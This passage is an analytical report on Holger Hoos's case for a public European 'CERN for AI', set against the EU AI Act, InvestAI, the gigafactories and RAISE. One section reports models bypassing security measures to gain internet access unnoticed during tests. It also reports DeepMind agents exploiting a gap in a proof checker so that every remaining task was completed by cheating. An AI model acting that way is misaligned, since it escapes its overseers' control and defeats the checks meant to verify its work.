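| A transparent process behind each model | Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
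| Carefully selected data, collected fairly | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Systems whose weaknesses people understand | Evaluation and risk reduction, for the most advanced models only |
| Values drawn from a broad public debate | No equivalent duty |
| Smaller models that use less energy | Disclosure of energy consumption, with no limit on size |
| A ban on research aimed at AGI | No equivalent, because the Act exempts research before release |

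The Act comes closest to his criteria on data, but the summary it requires gives the public much less information than the fully open process he wants. His views differ most clearly from the Act on open-source models. The Act partially exempts these models if their developers publish the weights and certain information about the model, whereas Hoos thinks publishing a model leaves the important questions unanswered. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risks, so a public European model at the leading edge would face the full set of duties.

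Those duties include evaluation, which only partly addresses his complaint about systems that nobody understands, because a developer can test a model thoroughly without knowing why it passes. The tests are also imperfect. Kutterer points to uncertainty about the methods for benchmarking models in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024).

### How the models of late 2026 affect his case

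In January 2024 Hoos thought language models made too many errors to help with "all but the most trivial programming exercises". That view is now out of date, as the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they also do research mathematics. In September 2026 *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the AI page of a German engineering magazine, reported that 10,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had found a possible singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, if the proof holds.

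Hoos was wrong about how far language models could improve, but he was partly right about logic. Much of the new mathematics combines language models with software that checks each step of a proof, which is similar to the combination he said was missing in 2023. He also named self-driving cars as a sign of progress towards AGI and said experts thought full autonomy was far away. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but only within limited areas.

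This weakens his warning that people credit AI with abilities it lacks, but it strengthens his case for rules, because more capable systems can do more damage and are harder to restrain. At a briefing in August 2026, published as Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), the moderator said that even developers seemed surprised by what their models could do. To solve test tasks, some models had bypassed security measures and obtained internet access unnoticed.

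*Künstliche Intelligenz* also describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to prove mathematical statements. One agent found a gap in the checking system, and within 27 minutes agents had completed every remaining task by cheating. Other agents exposed the cheating but couldn't stop it.

Both cases resemble what Hoos feared in 2023, when he said that intelligence could defeat safeguards. They also give reason to doubt his assurance that responsible development would make a public model safe, since the DeepMind agents exploited a flaw in the system meant to check their work. The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents, so the extra duties on the most advanced models cover such risks.

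## What investment does Hoos want beside the rules, and has the EU provided it?

Hoos wants European governments to build one large AI research centre, with its own staff and computers, and fund it long term. The EU has since announced far larger sums than he asked for, but most of that money would come from private investors, and none of it pays for the kind of centre he wants.

His fullest list of demands is in CLAIRE's statement of June 2023, which he prepared with Irgens. They asked for:

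- AI computing infrastructure that the public owns and operates;
- a "CERN for AI", where scientists would do leading research and early development;
- long-term funding for the research networks created since 2018;
- immediate money for neglected fields, notably language processing and generative AI;
- grants for individual researchers, for example from the European Research Council;
- effective leadership on AI at the top of the Commission, with a focused strategy.

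They hoped that Britain, Switzerland and Norway would support the effort too. That April, Hoos had told the Humboldt Foundation that the centre should be open to researchers from around the world. He expected European companies of all sizes to grow up around it. Without it, he thought, smaller firms would have to buy their AI from large American companies.

Hoos and Irgens took the public human genome project as their model. It gave public laboratories the data and the ability to sequence the genome, and companies could use both. They described the US-led project as a response to Celera Genomics.

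The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, eight years before Celera existed, so the company was the one trying to catch up. In AI, the public sector would start well behind companies that already have staff and computers. The genome is a good example of why basic knowledge should be public, but it gives little reason to expect a late public effort to succeed.

### Why more grants would not be enough

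The EU already pays for AI research through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. In an October 2023 article, Hoos and Irgens again complained that investments were scattered. They added that the Commission was in effect handing its funds back to the member states, and that there was little coordination with national programmes. American companies, they said, had instead concentrated people, computers and data on clear objectives.

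In January 2024, Hoos told Science|Business that some Commission officials liked the idea of a public AI model but wrongly believed that two or three Horizon projects could produce one. Such grants are worth tens of millions of euros and usually go to consortia spread over several countries. Hoos wanted scientists to leave their teaching and other research for a few years and work together in one place. He compared this to building a start-up, which nobody does successfully on the side.

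Hoos accepted that a public project couldn't match American salaries and hoped that enough good people would come anyway. He pointed out that his own doctoral students could all earn much more at an American technology company.

The case for concentrating investment is strongest for large models. Training one takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so ten small clusters in ten countries can't easily replace one big cluster. But spreading the money is a sensible way to back many ideas when nobody knows which line of research will work. Hoos himself had praised Canada's modest investment in universities.

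Hoos wants to keep the networks alongside the centre. He told Scholl that a network needs a hub, and described a large European computing centre with smaller ones in each country and further machines at individual sites. He was spending €1 million on a computer in Aachen at the time, but some of his research needed more capacity than any single group could afford.

### What it would cost

Hoos has given two cost figures, for different things. One is from April 2023, when he told the Humboldt Foundation that fairly well-developed plans for a major AI centre already existed and would cost about €10 billion. He thought the EU could find that much, as it had during the pandemic. He didn't say how many years the sum would cover or how much of it would be spent on computers.

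The second figure, from January 2024, was "small billions" of euros for a public AI model, covering salaries and new European computing infrastructure to train it.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, gives a much higher estimate in *Building CERN for AI*. It wants €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, two of its researchers compare the total to a third of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget.

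Without the data centres, the think tank's estimate falls to between €5 billion and €10 billion, so hardware may account for much of the difference from Hoos's figure. The higher estimate looks more realistic for a centre that has to keep up with the leading American companies. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the Commission expects each of its planned gigafactories, which are very large AI computing centres, to need at least €4–5 billion. Two of them would use up Hoos's budget, leaving nothing for staff.

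A centre that worked on the smaller, more reliable models Hoos prefers could cost much less. But he also wants Europe to stop depending on American models, and a cheaper centre would achieve this only if small models proved good enough for most purposes.

### Has the Commission built a CERN for AI?

In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) quotes her using the same phrase when she called the gigafactory partnership "akin to a CERN for AI".

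A second programme, RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe), followed in November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) describes it as a "virtual institute" that pools computing power, data and researchers. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) had announced it as another intended "CERN for AI".

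In February 2026 Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of "playing with words". They named six features that, in CAIRNE's view, made CERN successful, and argued that the Commission's initiatives bore little resemblance to CERN. They did not check the programmes against each feature, but the official descriptions make it possible to do so.

*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, describes the gigafactories as industrial facilities "led by industry". ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) reported in June that RAISE was still in its pilot phase. The part of RAISE devoted to AI research itself will go to a consortium of existing institutes, according to CORDIS's *Apply AI*.

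| Feature of CERN | Gigafactories | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty between governments | No: an EU regulation and a joint purchasing agreement | No: a Commission initiative within existing programmes |
| Only public money, and independence from industry, single states and the Commission | No: companies build and run them and provide most of the money | Partly: public money, but the Commission is in charge |
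| A scientific and a political delegate from each country on the governing body | No: each consortium runs its own site | No: an academic advisory board |
| Large, stable, long-term funding | Partly: large plans, but most of the EU's share depends on its next budget | No: a pilot worth €107 million |
| One physical site | No: up to seven projects in at least seven countries | No: a virtual institute |
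| Scientists who come from all over Europe and later return home | No: the main service is computing time | Partly: it links researchers, who stay at their own institutes |

So Hoos and Irgens are right that neither programme is a CERN. It's harder to say how much this matters, because we can't tell from one successful institution which of its features made it succeed.

The need for one site is the most debatable. Physicists have to travel to CERN to use its 27-kilometre accelerator, whereas AI researchers can use a computer from anywhere. Hogan (2025) reports in *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* that the Commission's own scientific advisers had recommended a "distributed institute for AI" in 2024, and RAISE is much closer to that than to CERN. Hoos answered, in his interview with Scholl, that CERN is also a place where people exchange ideas, and that the pandemic had shown how much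 easier this is in person. That is plausible, but it is a weaker reason for a single site than having to share an accelerator.

Stable funding matters more, and it is where RAISE is furthest from what Hoos wants. Science|Business reported that the core of RAISE was a €107 million series of Horizon Europe grant calls, including €30 million for foundation models in areas such as materials science and climate change. Hoos and Irgens had criticised this kind of funding in 2023. A single training run for a leading model currently costs about $500 million, so the whole series would pay for about a quarter of one.

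RAISE may do more for computing. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* mentions another €600 million from Horizon Europe to give scientists access to the gigafactories. That would meet a real need once the gigafactories are running.

### What the EU has committed and built

InvestAI's €200 billion seems to contain little new public money. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026), research director at Open Future, divides it into €50 billion from the Commission and €150 billion that private investors pledged over five years. She found that the Commission had assembled its part from programmes approved long before, probably with contributions from member states. She also asks whether the private money was coming anyway, since venture capital investment in Europe's AI firms had already grown by roughly 70% in 2025, to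 about $17.5 billion. EU officials declined to speak to Communications of the ACM about progress in finding contributors.

According to Warso, the private pledge was also conditional on Europe simplifying its laws. The investors were offering private money partly in return for less regulation, whereas Hoos had asked for public investment alongside regulation.

The gigafactory plan is more concrete, but it has shrunk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, reported that the Commission had first appeared committed to a €20 billion fund and then gradually reduced its contribution. The total is now about €30 billion, from three sources:

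| Source | Planned amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget | About €5 billion | €1 billion committed; the rest depends on the budget that starts in 2028 |
| Member states | About €5 billion | They must at least match the EU's share, and some are still arranging the money |
| Private investors | About €20 billion | Hoped for; the EU has yet to choose the projects |

According to Open Future, companies have to finance a gigafactory's construction before any of the committed €1 billion is paid out, because the EU and the member states promise only to buy computing time once the gigafactory is running. The EU's promise covers at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. In return, public authorities get a guaranteed share of the computing time, which they can give to researchers or public projects.

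The companies must find other customers for the rest, and under the tender these can include the large American cloud providers. Services that such customers run on the machines may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. This could make the sites profitable sooner, but part of a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on the American providers would then serve those providers.

No gigafactory exists yet. The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that nobody had bid and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. The lack of bids may mean little, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

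On 5 November the deadline for the four smaller projects moved again, to 4 February 2027, because member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the three larger projects stayed at 3 December. Bertuzzi reported in July that construction should begin in early 2027 and the sites should open by mid-2028.

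Europe has more public computing power than it did when Hoos and Irgens wrote their 2023 statement. Germany's JUPITER is one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A French machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, should follow in 2027. EuroHPC JU also oversees 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small companies free support.

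In February 2025 the European Commission put public support for the AI factories at €10 billion from EU and national budgets, the same sum Hoos had wanted for his centre two years earlier. Governments evidently could find the money, but they divided it among many sites. The Centre for Future Generations calculated that the maximum computing budget of one AI factory, €400 million, would buy about 5,000 leading chips, when American companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. This is good evidence for Hoos's complaint that Europe lacks focus, but weaker evidence for his complaint that it spends too little.

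The rest of the 2023 list has had a mixed response. The Commission now has an executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, although she is also responsible for security and democracy. It has also set aside money for generative AI, but the yearly sums look similar to earlier ones. The Commission planned in 2018 to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI, and a spokesperson cited the same amount in January 2024 when Science|Business asked about Hoos's proposal. Warso notes that in April 2026 the Commission presented €1 billion for the uptake of AI as a new milestone.

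### Could Europe run such a centre?

Europe has tried to compete with American technology companies before. In the 2000s France and Germany backed Quaero, an alternative to Google Search, which failed. Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure meant to rival Amazon's cloud services, had long delays. Hoos told Science|Business that such bad experiences made the Commission reluctant to invest on a large scale. He objected that none of today's technology giants would have got started with so much caution, and pointed to Airbus, CERN and the Apollo programme as successful public projects.

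Airbus is his best example, because it had to win customers from an established American rival. He told the Humboldt Foundation that most experts gave Airbus no chance against Boeing when it started in 1970. But Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, while Hoos expected Europe to catch up in AI "soon". Airliners also stay in production for decades, so a latecomer has more time to catch up than it would in AI.

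CERN is a weaker precedent for sovereignty. Hoos and Irgens are proud that the World Wide Web began there, but CERN made the web free for anyone to use, and American companies built the largest businesses on it. A CERN for AI that published its work could do excellent research and still leave Europe buying AI products from Californian companies.

There is also little agreement about who should be in charge. In January 2024 Hoos suggested a new organisation led by scientists, perhaps a joint undertaking. A joint undertaking is a partnership under EU law, such as EuroHPC JU, which is organising the gigafactories. By February 2026 he and Irgens wanted a treaty between willing countries, with no direct control by the Commission. They don't explain the change, but they may have lost patience with the Commission.

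The Centre for Future Generations still prefers a joint undertaking, because a treaty would take too long. EuroHPC JU began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN took almost three years to go from a first resolution to a treaty in force, and three more to start its first accelerator. At that pace, a CERN for AI agreed today would have its first computer in about 2032. A treaty would protect the AI centre from changes of government and of Commission, but its planned research might be out of date by then.

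The think tank also wants companies to help pay, but member countries to keep control. Hoos and Irgens want only public money, to protect decisions from private interests. If the think tank's cost estimate is right, this would take at least three times the public money planned for the gigafactories.

Some experts would rather improve what Europe already has. Kimmo Koski, who heads the Finnish computing centre CSC, told Hogan that the EU should make the most of EuroHPC instead of "reinventing the wheel". CSC hosts one of EuroHPC's supercomputers, so he has a stake in the programme, but a programme that already works can expand faster than a new institution can start. Expanding EuroHPC would not give Hoos the full-time research staff he wants, though. Matteo Cinelli, a computer scientist in Rome, warned that the gigafactories could become slow, centralised institutions that few people can use,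 and a single research centre would run the same risk. Hoos admitted to Science|Business that European bureaucracy worried him, but less than growing technological dependence did.

A public centre would not end that dependence by itself, because it would need AI chips, and Europe relies on foreign companies for the most advanced ones. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission has signed memoranda with the American chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm for the gigafactories. Hoos and Irgens do not discuss chips in either article. A centre that owned its computers could keep using them if an American government cut off supplies, but the Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years.
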